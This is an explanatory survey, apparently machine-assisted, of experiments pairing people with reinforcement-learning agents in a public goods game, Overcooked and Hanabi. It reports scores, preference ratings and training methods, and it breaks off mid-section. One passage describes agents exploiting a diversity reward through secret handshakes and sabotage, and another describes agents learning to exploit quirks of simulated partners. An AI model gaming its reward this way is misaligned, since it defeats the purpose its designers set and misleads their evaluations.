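# Experiments that put people alongside deep reinforcement-learning partners and rule designers

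## What these experiments are and why people were brought in

Between 2019 and 2025 several research groups, most often at Google DeepMind, paid people to play online games with software agents that had learned by trial and error. In some studies the agent was another player, while in others it set the rules, for example by deciding how to divide a fund the players had all contributed to. The researchers wanted to know whether agents that scored well among other agents would also do well among people, and what people would think of them.

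In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four strangers meet in an online lobby and play a game for 20 to 30 minutes. Each player could earn up to £8, made up of a fixed payment and a bonus that depended on the coins they earned. In every round, each player received some coins and divided them between a private account and a common project. The coins in the project were multiplied by 1.6 and returned to the players, in equal shares for the first ten rounds. A "referee" decided how to divide them for the next ten rounds, and a different referee did so for ten more. According to the preprint, the screens identified the referees only as "A" and "B", each with its own colour and symbol. The players then voted on which referee they wanted for four final rounds, which also earned money. One referee was a neural network that the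 researchers had trained to win this vote, and the other, in most sessions, was a fixed formula they had chosen as its rival, but the players were not told which was which.

### How the agents learn, and with whom

A neural network is a large adjustable function that turns input numbers into output numbers, and training changes it bit by bit. In deep reinforcement learning, the network receives a description of the situation, picks an action and gets a numerical reward. Training then makes actions that led to more reward more likely. The cooking-game agent and the referee both learn their strategies this way, without anyone programming them in. The cooking-game agent receives a picture of the kitchen. It can stand still, move in one of four directions or handle whatever is in front of it, and it gets a reward when a soup is served. The referee receives what each of the four players had and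 gave in the current round, outputs four shares that add up to one, and gets votes as its reward.

All this trial and error takes an enormous number of games, and the easiest opponent to supply is the agent itself. In self-play, an agent trains only with copies of itself, which is how programs reached and passed human level in chess and Go. Those are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that an optimal strategy in such games comes with a worst-case guarantee. If the opponent does something odd, the agent does at least as well as it would have done against a perfect opponent, so it doesn't need to know anything about people.

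The guarantee doesn't hold once players need each other. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward and the only difficulty is coordination. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used one based on the video game Overcooked, where two chefs share a kitchen and both score whenever either delivers a soup. Their simplest illustration is two players who meet head-on and have to get past each other. They can pass if both step to their own right or both step to their own left. An agent trained in self-play settles on one side, say the right, and then never collides with its copy, so its training score is perfect. When it meets a person who steps left, the two end up on the same side every time, unless the person gives way. The training score doesn't reveal this problem, because both habits earn the same score in self-play.

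Mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, add a different difficulty. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) includes a game called Clean Up, in which players earn reward by harvesting berries that grow poorly when a nearby river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river helps everybody, but the player who is cleaning isn't harvesting. A good partner in this game has to do more than predict where the other will move. How much one player is willing to clean may well depend on whether the others look like free riders, who benefit from others' contributions while giving little or nothing.

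Most situations involve at least some common interest. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of the simplest games, in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes. Very few of the 144 distinct games of this kind are pure conflict.

### The shared fund, worked through

The game in the opening scene is a version of the linear public goods game, a standard tool for studying collective action. Each of $k$ players starts the round with an endowment of $e_i$ coins and contributes $c_i$ of them. The fund grows by a multiplier $r$, and in the standard version every player gets an equal share of it. Player $i$ therefore goes home with

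$$e_i - c_i + \frac{r}{k}\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_k).$$

With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, a contributed coin becomes 1.6 coins for the group. The giver's share of that is 1.6 / 4 = 0.4. So giving a coin makes the group 0.6 richer and the giver 0.6 poorer. Suppose everyone has 10 coins and either gives all of them or none:

| Who contributes | Fund after multiplying | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with | Group total |
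|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 64 | 16 | – | 64 |
| Three of four | 48 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| One of four | 16 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| Nobody | 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

A player who expects the other three to contribute can earn 16 coins by joining them or 22 by holding back. A player who expects nobody else to contribute can earn 4 by contributing or 10 by holding back. Holding back earns 6 coins more whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, all four end with 10 when they could have had 16. The dilemma exists because the multiplier lies between 1 and the number of players. Below 1, contributing would reduce the group's total as well, and above 4, even a selfish player would earn more by contributing.

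All of this follows from splitting the fund equally. A referee could instead return 1.6 coins to each player for every coin that player put in. Contributing would then be profitable for everyone, so no one would be tempted to free ride. But suppose one player starts with 10 coins and the others with 2. If they all contribute everything, the rich player ends with 16 and the others with 3.2, so the gap grows from 8 coins to 12.8. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether people would prefer that gap or an equal split that invites free riding.

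Economists call such a rule, which turns what players do into what they receive, a mechanism. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules that lead to good outcomes even when people pursue their own interests. Whoever sets the rule is the mechanism designer, or social planner. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) introduce the field in *Deep mechanism design* with its textbook success, the second-price auction. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at £100 can do no better than bid £100. Bidding £130 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between £100 and £130, and then the bidder overpays. Bidding £80 changes it only if the best rival bid is between £80 and £100, and then the bidder misses the chance to buy the painting for less than they value it. Under the more familiar rule, where winners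 pay what they bid, everyone has a reason to bid less than they think the painting is worth.

Such clean results are rare. Tacchetti and colleagues note that even the auction with two bidders and two items is only partly solved, which is one reason to let a network search for a rule instead of deriving it. Another is that the proof about the second-price auction assumes bidders work out their best move, while real people use rules of thumb, weigh losses more heavily than gains and respond to how a choice is presented. A designer who misjudges how people behave may produce a rule that fails in practice.

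### What the people are for

An agent in these studies is either a co-player, which plays the game with a person, or a mechanism designer, which decides from outside the game what the players get. Researchers test whether a co-player makes a good partner or rival. Dafoe and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between the perspective of an individual who tries to cooperate and that of a planner who tries to make a whole population better off.

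People can have three jobs, sometimes in the same study. They can supply training data by playing games that the researchers record. They can be test partners, who play with the finished agent (or under its rule) but had no part in its training. They can also be judges, who say or show which agent they prefer. The first job is optional. Strouse and colleagues trained their main agent without human data, as their paper's title indicates, but they still needed people as test partners and judges.

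When researchers do use human data, they rarely train the agent on live people. Koster and colleagues explain that doing so would have cost too much and taken too long. According to their preprint, they updated the referee network 10,000 times and used 1,024 simulated ten-round games for each update, or about ten million games in total. Their human training records held only 4,809 games. To make up the difference, they built virtual players, which are models that are fitted to human game records and stand in for people while an agent trains. Each virtual player was a small network that received all four players' endowments, contributions and payouts and learned to predict how many coins a particular human would put in next. A separate formula, also based on human records, converted a virtual player's earnings into a probability of voting for one referee over the other.

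A virtual player is only as accurate as the records it is based on, though. As the referee's rule changes during training, it can create situations that no recorded person ever faced, and the virtual players then have to extrapolate. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this as a paradox, because a good rule requires good models of people, and those models require records of how people behave under that rule. The final test with new participants therefore matters, because virtual voters could rate a rule highly either because it is popular with people or because it exploits errors in how they imitate people.

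Researchers can learn what people prefer in two ways. A stated preference is what people say when asked. Strouse and colleagues asked participants after every two games which of their last two partners they had preferred, and how strongly. A revealed preference is what people choose when the choice has consequences for them. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2022), which used a two-player coin-collecting game, let participants who had just played with an agent choose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. Politeness is less likely to influence this choice than a questionnaire answer, because the choice determines how the participant plays the next round.

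The vote on the referees affects what the voters earn, so it too belongs with revealed preferences, even though Tacchetti and colleagues call it "stated". Koster and colleagues set the chance of getting referee A in the last rounds equal to A's share of the four votes, so three votes for A meant a 75% chance of A. Each vote moved that chance by 25 percentage points whatever the other three did, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference.

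Participants' pay depends on results for the same reason. If the coins were worthless, players would lose nothing by giving them all away, and the public goods game would contain no dilemma. With a bonus attached, a player who contributes gives up real money in the hope that others will do the same. Economists call such a design incentive-compatible. The sums are small, but they give players some financial reason to be selfish, which a questionnaire about generosity cannot do.

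### Scores among agents, and the call of 2020

Around 2020, most researchers in this field worked without human participants. Strouse and colleagues observe that researchers had typically evaluated agents against other agents and had seldom tested strong agents with humans, particularly outside competitive games. They explain that other agents are a "cheap proxy" for people, and they used that proxy themselves to decide which agents to test with humans.

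Melting Pot, a test suite that Leibo and colleagues released in July 2021, is a large-scale example of such testing, with more than 80 scenarios. Other researchers train their agents in a game for as long as they like, and the agents then play it with a "background population" of bots they never encountered in training. In some scenarios the bots are a minority among the tested agents, and in others a single tested agent has to fit in with a group of bots. The main score is the average reward of the tested agents, excluding the bots.

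This is a much harder test than self-play, and an agent that always steps right could fail it. Leibo and colleagues suggested that a drop in the bots' own rewards might indicate how an agent would affect humans, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) described using unfamiliar partners to "simulate questions of human compatibility". But these partners were still bots, also trained with reinforcement learning. A bad partner could lower their rewards, but they had no way to report that they disliked one.

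Work on rule designers had the same gap. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist, a planner from 2020 that learned to set income taxes in a simulated world where workers gathered materials, traded them and built houses. It was scored on total income multiplied by a measure of equality. The researchers chose this formula without input from the taxpayers.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Dafoe and colleagues circulated in December 2020, argued that machine learning had paid too much attention to games of pure conflict. They sorted papers by keyword, admittedly a rough method, and found that around 10–15% of the citations that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers made to multi-agent work were to work on such games, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research. They wanted more work on games of common interest and, above all, on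 games with mixed motives, since questions of trust and commitment arise only in mixed-motive games.

They argued that groups containing both humans and machines are likely to behave differently from groups of either alone, and that a machine meant for human partners is more likely to succeed if its design accounts for human mental shortcuts, culture and expectations. Their example was self-driving cars that coped well with other autonomous vehicles but struggled with human drivers, who assert themselves in small ways such as inching forward at a junction. They expected that AI researchers studying cooperation among humans would have to borrow methods from social psychology, sociology and behavioural economics.

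The experiments began before this appeal, as researchers had already put people into the Overcooked kitchen in 2019. Seven of the paper's eight authors were at DeepMind, where much of the later work took place, and two of them, Edward Hughes and Kevin McKee, co-wrote the Overcooked study of 2021. To some extent, they were calling for work they were about to do themselves. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a notice from GovAI, the research centre where Dafoe worked, the paper also led to a $15 million foundation to support others' research on these problems.

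The paper also briefly proposes that people decide what an institution's rule should achieve and that an AI system work out the rule. Dafoe and colleagues warned that a learned rule might well be harder to understand than a familiar one, even if it performed better, and they doubted that people value only performance in a system such as an election. Koster and colleagues adopted this division of labour in their referee game, where the participants set the goal by voting. They gave the network no memory, partly to keep its rule simple enough to describe.

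## Overcooked: agents that must cook with an unfamiliar person

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of Overcooked because they wanted a game where coordination is hard. The game has since become a standard test for agents that must work with strangers. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup is worth 20 points.

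Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, most of which pose a particular coordination problem. In Coordination Ring, a narrow corridor circles a central counter, so the chefs collide unless they walk round it in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, one chef can reach only the onions and dishes and the other only the pots and the serving counter, so neither can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, chefs can carry onions the long way round or save time by passing them across the middle. Cramped Room is a small kitchen. Asymmetric Advantages gives each chef a separate room, one better placed for filling pots and the other for serving.

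Self-play agents learn habits in these kitchens that work only with copies of themselves. In Coordination Ring, Carroll and colleagues saw agents expect traffic in a given stretch to move in one direction and keep bumping into the human until the human gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom pot instead, the agent kept waiting for soup from the top one.

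The guarantee that protects a self-play agent in chess does not apply when it must cooperate with an unfamiliar partner. In a toy game from Carroll and colleagues, the agent picks the branch that would earn them both 8 points if its partner played perfectly. The partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst possible result.

### Training with a model of people

The obvious remedy is to let the agent practise with a partner that plays like a person. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of online workers cooking together and dropped the games that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, which left 76 across the five kitchens. They split these games in half and fitted a model to each half by behavioural cloning, training a network to predict the human's next move from the current situation. The agent trained with one model, and the other, the "human proxy", served only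 as a test partner.

These were crude imitations. They sometimes walked into each other over and over, so the researchers made them take a random step after three time steps in the same spot.

The main comparison was between three agents. The first trained in self-play, and the second came from a population of three agents that trained with one another. The third trained with the virtual player after a warm-up in self-play, because without the warm-up it tended to let the virtual player do all the cooking. The first two did very well with partners trained the same way. With the human proxy, they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people, and the third agent beat them both. The proxy's clumsiness explains only part of the drop, since an agent trained with the proxy itself scored far higher with it.

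Carroll and colleagues then tested the agents with 60 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each of whom played with one of the three agents in all five kitchens. The agent that had trained with the virtual player scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about level with the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = .01 against self-play). In some kitchens, it and its human partner outscored pairs of humans.

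The advantage was smaller than the proxy had suggested, though. The proxy never learned during a game, but Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the bad partners. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent would take only one route to the serving counter, even when someone was standing in the way, and people learned to stand somewhere else.

Some participants barely cooked, which was another thing the proxy couldn't do. They watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see where it would fail, since they knew it was an AI. The researchers removed 41 games, including some that were broken for other reasons. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = .06), but the advantage over the population agent remains significant. It's reasonable to leave out people who aren't trying to play, but an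 agent that works with the public will meet some of them, and a model fitted to the better games between humans doesn't represent them.

Carroll and colleagues also considered that the virtual player might have helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely but acknowledged that enough variety might recover most of the lost score without any human data.

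### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues tested more or less that idea two years later. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages.

1. They trained 32 agents separately, each in self-play, with only the random starting values of the networks differing. Because the agents never met, they could settle on different habits. The researchers saved snapshots of each one during training, known as checkpoints, and kept three: the untrained network, the one that scored closest to half its final score, and the finished one.
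2. They trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 networks. Only the new agent learned. The partners stayed frozen, so the new agent had to adapt to them and couldn't count on them adapting to it.

The 32 agents differ in their habits, and the checkpoints add variety in skill. An untrained network acts at random, and a half-trained one plays something like a beginner. The checkpoints require no extra training because every training run passes through those stages anyway.

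Training with the partners' earlier checkpoints mattered a great deal. Strouse and colleagues built their own human proxy and counted the soups that it and the agent delivered together. The pair delivered 10.6 soups per game when the agent was trained with the full method, but only 4.7 when it was trained with just the 32 finished partners. When the agent was tested with untrained partners, the score fell from 8.6 to 1.0, so agents trained only with experts apparently cooperate poorly with novices. Varying the design of the partners' networks as well added nothing. The number of partners mattered less than the checkpoints. Four partners with all their checkpoints gave 8.4 soups, well above the result for 32 partners without them, and going from 32 to 128 partners hardly helped.

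The human study had 114 participants in the United States, recruited through the website Prolific. Each played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with changing partners. They received $4 plus a bonus of 10 cents per soup. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 67 soups per person and a little over three per game.

People delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together, or an agent that had trained with a virtual player, as in the 2019 study (p < .001 for each). Removing the checkpoints lowered the score with people too.

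Tests in simulation had already correctly predicted that Fictitious Co-Play would score highest with people. Before recruiting anyone, Strouse and colleagues paired all four agents with artificial partners that none of them had met: the human proxy, a mixed group of self-play agents, and untrained networks. Fictitious Co-Play came first with every group. With the human proxy, it even beat the agent that had trained with a virtual player, although the proxy was roughly the partner that agent had trained for.

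But they also asked participants which partners they preferred. The virtual-player agent and the population agent didn't differ significantly in soups delivered, yet people clearly preferred the virtual-player agent (p = .003). No count of soups would have revealed that, and studies of the card game Hanabi and of a coin-collecting game have also found preferences that scores don't explain. People preferred Fictitious Co-Play to all its rivals as well, although against the virtual-player agent only narrowly (p = .047). (There were fewer preference ratings than games, so a weaker result there needn't mean a weaker effect.)

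The recorded games offer some clues about what people liked. In kitchens with two pots, humans and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also spent more of its time moving than the others did, which suggests that it got blocked less. One participant said that some partners moved around them while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

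### Partners with other habits and other wishes

Fictitious Co-Play relies on chance to make its partners differ, so 32 separate runs may still produce similar habits. To make the habits differ, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, trained pairs of agents one after another and rewarded each new pair for scoring well together and badly with members of earlier pairs. They rewarded bad scores with earlier pairs because two pairs that can swap members without losing points differ only superficially.

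An agent can exploit this reward by opening with a secret handshake, such as putting a plate in an odd place, and sabotaging the game if its partner doesn't respond correctly. A pair that does this looks different from its predecessors even if it cooks in exactly the same way. Sarkar and colleagues countered this by starting some practice games from positions that mismatched partners had produced and rewarding the pair for playing well from there. An agent could then no longer infer from a failed handshake that sabotage would be rewarded.

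They trained a final agent on the resulting set of habits and tested it with 25 people. In Coordination Ring, it averaged 3.68, compared with 2.08 for a self-play agent and 3.25 for an expert human partner. The agent got the best ratings on every survey question. Users complained that the self-play agent blocked them or stood around the onions doing nothing.

The researchers then checked which styles the participants had used. Twenty of the 25 participants played most often in the style of the first pair, which had come from ordinary self-play. But nobody kept to a single style throughout, so a self-play agent that could handle only that style would have failed these twenty whenever they departed from it.

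All these practice partners play to score points. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, designed a kitchen in which Fictitious Co-Play fails because of this. The customers accept soup made of three onions or three tomatoes, but a mixed soup is worth nothing. The tomatoes are farther away, so onion soup is the better choice, and every practice partner learned to make only that. If a person wants tomato soup and puts a tomato in the pot, the agent adds an onion and ruins the soup.

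Yu and colleagues' remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives some practice partners secret wishes. They wrote the partner's private reward as a weighted sum of events,

$$R_w = w_1 n_1 + w_2 n_2 + \dots + w_m n_m,$$

where $n_j$ records whether event $j$ has just happened and $w_j$ is a randomly chosen weight. Picking up a tomato might be worth 0, 10 or 20, and putting an onion in the pot −10, 0 or 10. The partner may or may not also care about the game's own points. The researchers trained 36 such partners, kept the 18 that behaved most differently from one another, and added 18 ordinary ones.

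With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 15.6 and the new agent scored 277.9. Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers, most of whom had never played Overcooked, with 12 for each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely with four agents and ranked them by helpfulness. Then they played 24 games in which they tried to score as high as possible.

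The enormous gap between the agents' scores with the scripted partner disappeared when they played with people in the tomato kitchen. In one of the two starting positions, people averaged 351 with Fictitious Co-Play and 332 with the new agent, a difference well within the spread between games. People who want a high score can notice what the agent is doing and make onion soup themselves. The agents still behaved differently when tomatoes were already in the pot. The new agent correctly added another tomato 1.41 times per game on average, while Fictitious Co-Play never did, and participants in that kitchen generally called the new agent the best partner. The scripted partner had exposed a real fault, but it greatly exaggerated how many points the fault would lose with people, because it could not adapt as they did.

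The new agent did raise scores in a kitchen with three pots and several kinds of orders. People averaged 383 points with it and 317 with Fictitious Co-Play, mainly because the new agent used the middle pot. Participants preferred it in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked another method's agent higher.

### Human data returns

By this point researchers seemed to have concluded that agents didn't need human data. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, with 80 people from Prolific and nine agents, on Counter Circuit and a harder version with both onions and tomatoes.

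Their own method, GAMMA, trains a model to generate practice partners. The model compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that describe how a player behaved, and learns to reproduce the player's moves from those numbers. Feeding it new numbers produces a new partner, whose style may fall between those of the recorded players. The recordings can come from artificial agents, people, or both. If some come from people, the researchers can also sample mostly numbers close to those of the human games.

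The scores below are averages from play with real people. "Direct" means the agent trained with the original partners (or, for human games, with a virtual player fitted by behavioural cloning), and "invented" means it trained with partners from the generative model.

| Source of practice partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, invented | Two-ingredient kitchen, direct | Two-ingredient kitchen, invented |
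|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| Sarkar and colleagues' method | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Population rewarded for variety | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Population rewarded for variety, plus human games | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

The 2019 virtual-player method beat Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, by a wide margin in the harder one. Strouse and colleagues had found the opposite. The comparison isn't quite fair to Fictitious Co-Play, because Liang and colleagues gave it 8 separately trained partners instead of the original 32. But in Strouse and colleagues' own tests with a human proxy, cutting the number to 8 lowered the score by only about a seventh, so having fewer partners probably isn't the whole explanation. Partners can also disagree in more ways in the harder kitchen, and a few dozen human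 games may cover the likely disagreements better than artificial partners that were all trained to score points.

Invented partners usually helped, but the varied population's small gain in Counter Circuit could easily be chance (p = .64). Combining artificial and human games worked best in both kitchens, but in the harder one its lead over the simple virtual-player method wasn't significant (p = .43).

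This time, simulation would have been a poor guide to how the agents performed with people. The combined method ended up no better than the virtual-player recipe when the partner was a human proxy, but with people in Counter Circuit it scored 91 to the recipe's 54. Liang and colleagues explain that an agent trained with one imitation of people learns to exploit the quirks of such imitations, so it looks good when tested with another. They had expected this and treated the human study as the deciding test.

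Participants also rated each agent after playing with it. The ratings mostly followed the scores, with exceptions. People rated the agent built with Sarkar and colleagues' method highly in Counter Circuit, where six of the eight other agents outscored it. In the harder kitchen, the agent that had trained with invented human-like partners scored lower on average than the one that had trained with the plain virtual player, but people rated it higher. Participants commented mainly on whether a partner adapted and whether its actions made sense. One was pleased that the agent began leaving onions on the counter after the participant had started doing so.

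### Changing strategy during the game

The agents described so far have to work out implicitly what kind of partner they have. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (November 2025) presents TALENTS, an agent that keeps an explicit running guess. The researchers again compressed each recorded game between artificial agents into a few numbers, but then sorted the results into clusters, each representing a type of partner (11 types in one of the kitchens). They trained the agent to respond to every type and gave it the partner's type during training.

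With a stranger, the agent has to guess. At each time step, every type $c$ yields a prediction of the partner's next move, and the agent follows the type that currently has the most weight. After seeing the actual move, it updates the weights in two steps:

$$\tilde{w}_c \propto w_c\, e^{-\eta \ell_c}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

Here $\ell_c$ measures how badly type $c$ predicted the move, $\eta$ sets how strongly errors count, and $K$ is the number of types. The first step moves weight towards the types that predicted well and keeps the total at one. The second takes a fraction $\alpha$ of all the weight and divides it equally among the types. With $\alpha$ at 0.4 and 11 types, no type falls below about 3.6%, so the agent can quickly return to one it had nearly ruled out. When the researchers swapped one artificial partner for another halfway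 through a game, a version without the second step failed to detect the change and lost points.

They recruited 119 people for a more demanding Overcooked with two recipes and a time limit on orders. Each person played three four-minute games in one kitchen, one each with TALENTS, a GAMMA agent, and an agent trained directly on the same artificial partners. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. People also reported smoother teamwork with TALENTS and more trust in it, but those differences were significant only against the directly trained agent. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks, and the degrees of freedom in their tests imply that about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings. That sample may have been too small to detect a modest difference in trust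 between TALENTS and GAMMA.

TALENTS used no human data in training, and it beat a GAMMA agent that had also trained only on artificial partners. It wasn't compared with the version of GAMMA that used human games, so the question that Carroll and colleagues raised remains open.

### Letting people set the partner's behaviour

An agent can also let the person decide how it behaves instead of guessing. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained an agent that receives three numbers along with its view of the kitchen, which set how much extra reward or penalty it gets for putting onions in the pot, putting soup in a dish and delivering the soup. The numbers changed at random between training games, so the agent learned to adjust its behavior to their values.

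In a first experiment, 59 people played with both this agent and a self-play agent. The new agent's three numbers were all set to zero and hidden. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, people delivered more soups with the new agent and usually preferred it. In Forced Coordination, only one chef can do any of the three things the numbers affect, so varying the numbers gave the agent little useful practice.

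The second experiment, with 116 people, separated control from performance. Everyone played with three versions of the same agent. In one, they chose before each round whether to encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of two behaviours, handling onions and serving. In another, they could see these settings but not change them, and in the third, the settings were hidden. After each round, they rated the partner on a 21-step scale.

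For the same number of soups, people rated the controllable partner about 1.6 steps more effective and 1.4 steps more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings. One more soup per round raised these ratings by about 1.2 steps, slightly less than having control did. People also rated the controllable partner 0.9 steps more effective and 0.8 steps more enjoyable than the one with visible, fixed settings, even though they found the two equally predictable, so knowing what the partner would do might explain only part of the benefit of control. However, when a partner seemed to ignore its settings, people marked it down more if they had chosen the settings themselves.

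Participants then picked a partner for a final round, again with a bonus for each soup. In every kitchen, they were most likely to choose the controllable partner, which agrees with their ratings. In three of the five kitchens, people tended to set it to encourage one task and discourage the other, although different settings scored at least as well on average. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as willingness to give up some points for a partner with one clear job. But after only three rounds with the controls, participants may not have known which settings scored best.

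## Hanabi: how people rate card-playing partners

In Overcooked, both chefs can see the whole kitchen, so a person can usually tell what a partner is doing and work around it. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's hand except their own, so they depend on each other to learn what they hold. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players work together to build one pile per colour, from 1 up to 5, and score a point for every card in the piles, up to a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all of a partner's cards that match it. No other communication is allowed. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and the team regains one by discarding a card or correctly playing a 5. If a player plays a card that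 doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when the last life is gone or shortly after the deck runs out.

### What a hint means

Hanabi players have too few hints to describe every card, so they read more into a hint than its literal meaning. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a player who learns that their leftmost card is a 2 when some of the 1s are already on the table. Most people would assume the card is playable, although nobody has mentioned its colour. A shared way of reading hints like this is called a convention.

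Suppose the blue pile has reached 2, and your partner hints that exactly one of your cards is blue. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes a common human convention in which singling out a card usually means that it's ready to play. So you play it, expecting a blue 3. But your partner was using a different convention, in which a colour hint means "keep this card", and the card is the blue 5. The team loses a life and, because there is only one blue 5, can no longer score more than 24.

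The partner in this example resembles a learned agent called Other-Play. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the agent, reports that it tends to use colour hints either to save a card or to prepare for a number hint. Experienced human players don't typically do this, but they can understand it. Ordinary self-play produces much stranger conventions. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained agent took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Self-play agents averaged 24 points with copies of themselves and 2.5 with separately trained ones.

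Other-Play makes such codes harder to learn by shuffling the names of the colours separately for each player in every training game. If one player's blue may be the other's red, "blue means discard" is useless as a code. Formally, the agent looks for a strategy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected score of two strategies that play together and $\phi$ is a random relabelling of the colours. Self-play would maximise $J(\pi,\pi)$ instead. The strongest version of Other-Play, which also practised predicting whether its own cards were playable, averaged 22 points with separately trained agents of the same kind.

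Hu and colleagues also tried this version with 20 members of a board game club, who averaged 15.75 points with it and 9.15 with a self-play agent. For comparison, Kantack gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website. However, *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, notes that people online often abandon a game once a perfect score is no longer possible, so such records are biased.

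### Similar scores, different ratings

Hu and colleagues' score of nearly 16 with strangers looked promising, but they hadn't asked the players what they thought of their partners. Siu, Peña and colleagues, most of them at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, asked players this in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021). They compared Other-Play with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it, because it was designed for unfamiliar partners, unlike SmartBot.

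Each of the 29 participants played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. They rated the agent after every game and compared the two at the end. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another $50.

The scores did not differ significantly (p = .709). A sample this small can't show that the agents were equally good, but it gives no sign that Other-Play was weaker. The participants still favoured SmartBot in seven of the eight final comparisons. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, found it more reliable and thought it was the better player. They also felt that they and SmartBot understood each other better. They were split only on mental workload, and that result may make Other-Play look better than it was, because some people found it undemanding after they had given up on working with it. One said of their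 hints, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice. All three scored more in total with Other-Play than with SmartBot, one of them by 70 points to 35 over three games. Yet all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

Much of the dislike came from experienced players. The 19 participants who considered themselves experts rated Other-Play far lower than the 10 novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which doesn't work with a partner that follows unfamiliar conventions. They also point out that human players often agree on conventions before a game and review the game afterwards, whereas Other-Play was tested without either.

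MIT's news article about the study, *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, reported that people "consistently hated playing with their AI teammate". That is too strong, because the novices rated the two agents similarly after each game. The study also compared just one learned agent with one rule-based agent, so it couldn't show whether people disliked learned partners in general or only this one.

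### Can games between agents predict the ratings?

Four years later, four of the same researchers tested more agents with many more people. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) looked for measures, computed from games between agents, that would predict how people rate those agents. Such a measure could be part of the training reward, since asking people for millions of ratings is impractical.

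The human experiment used eight agents. Three followed fixed instructions: SmartBot, a simpler program called HolmesBot, and RandomBot, which picks any legal move. The other five had learned to play: Other-Play and Any-Play, whose training resembles Fictitious Co-Play, and three agents trained by off-belief learning. In off-belief learning, the level 1 agent acts only on the facts about the cards and reads no hidden meaning into its partner's moves. The level 2 agent assumes that its partner plays like level 1, and so on up to level 4. Conventions can therefore develop from the literal meaning of the hints rather than from arbitrary codes.

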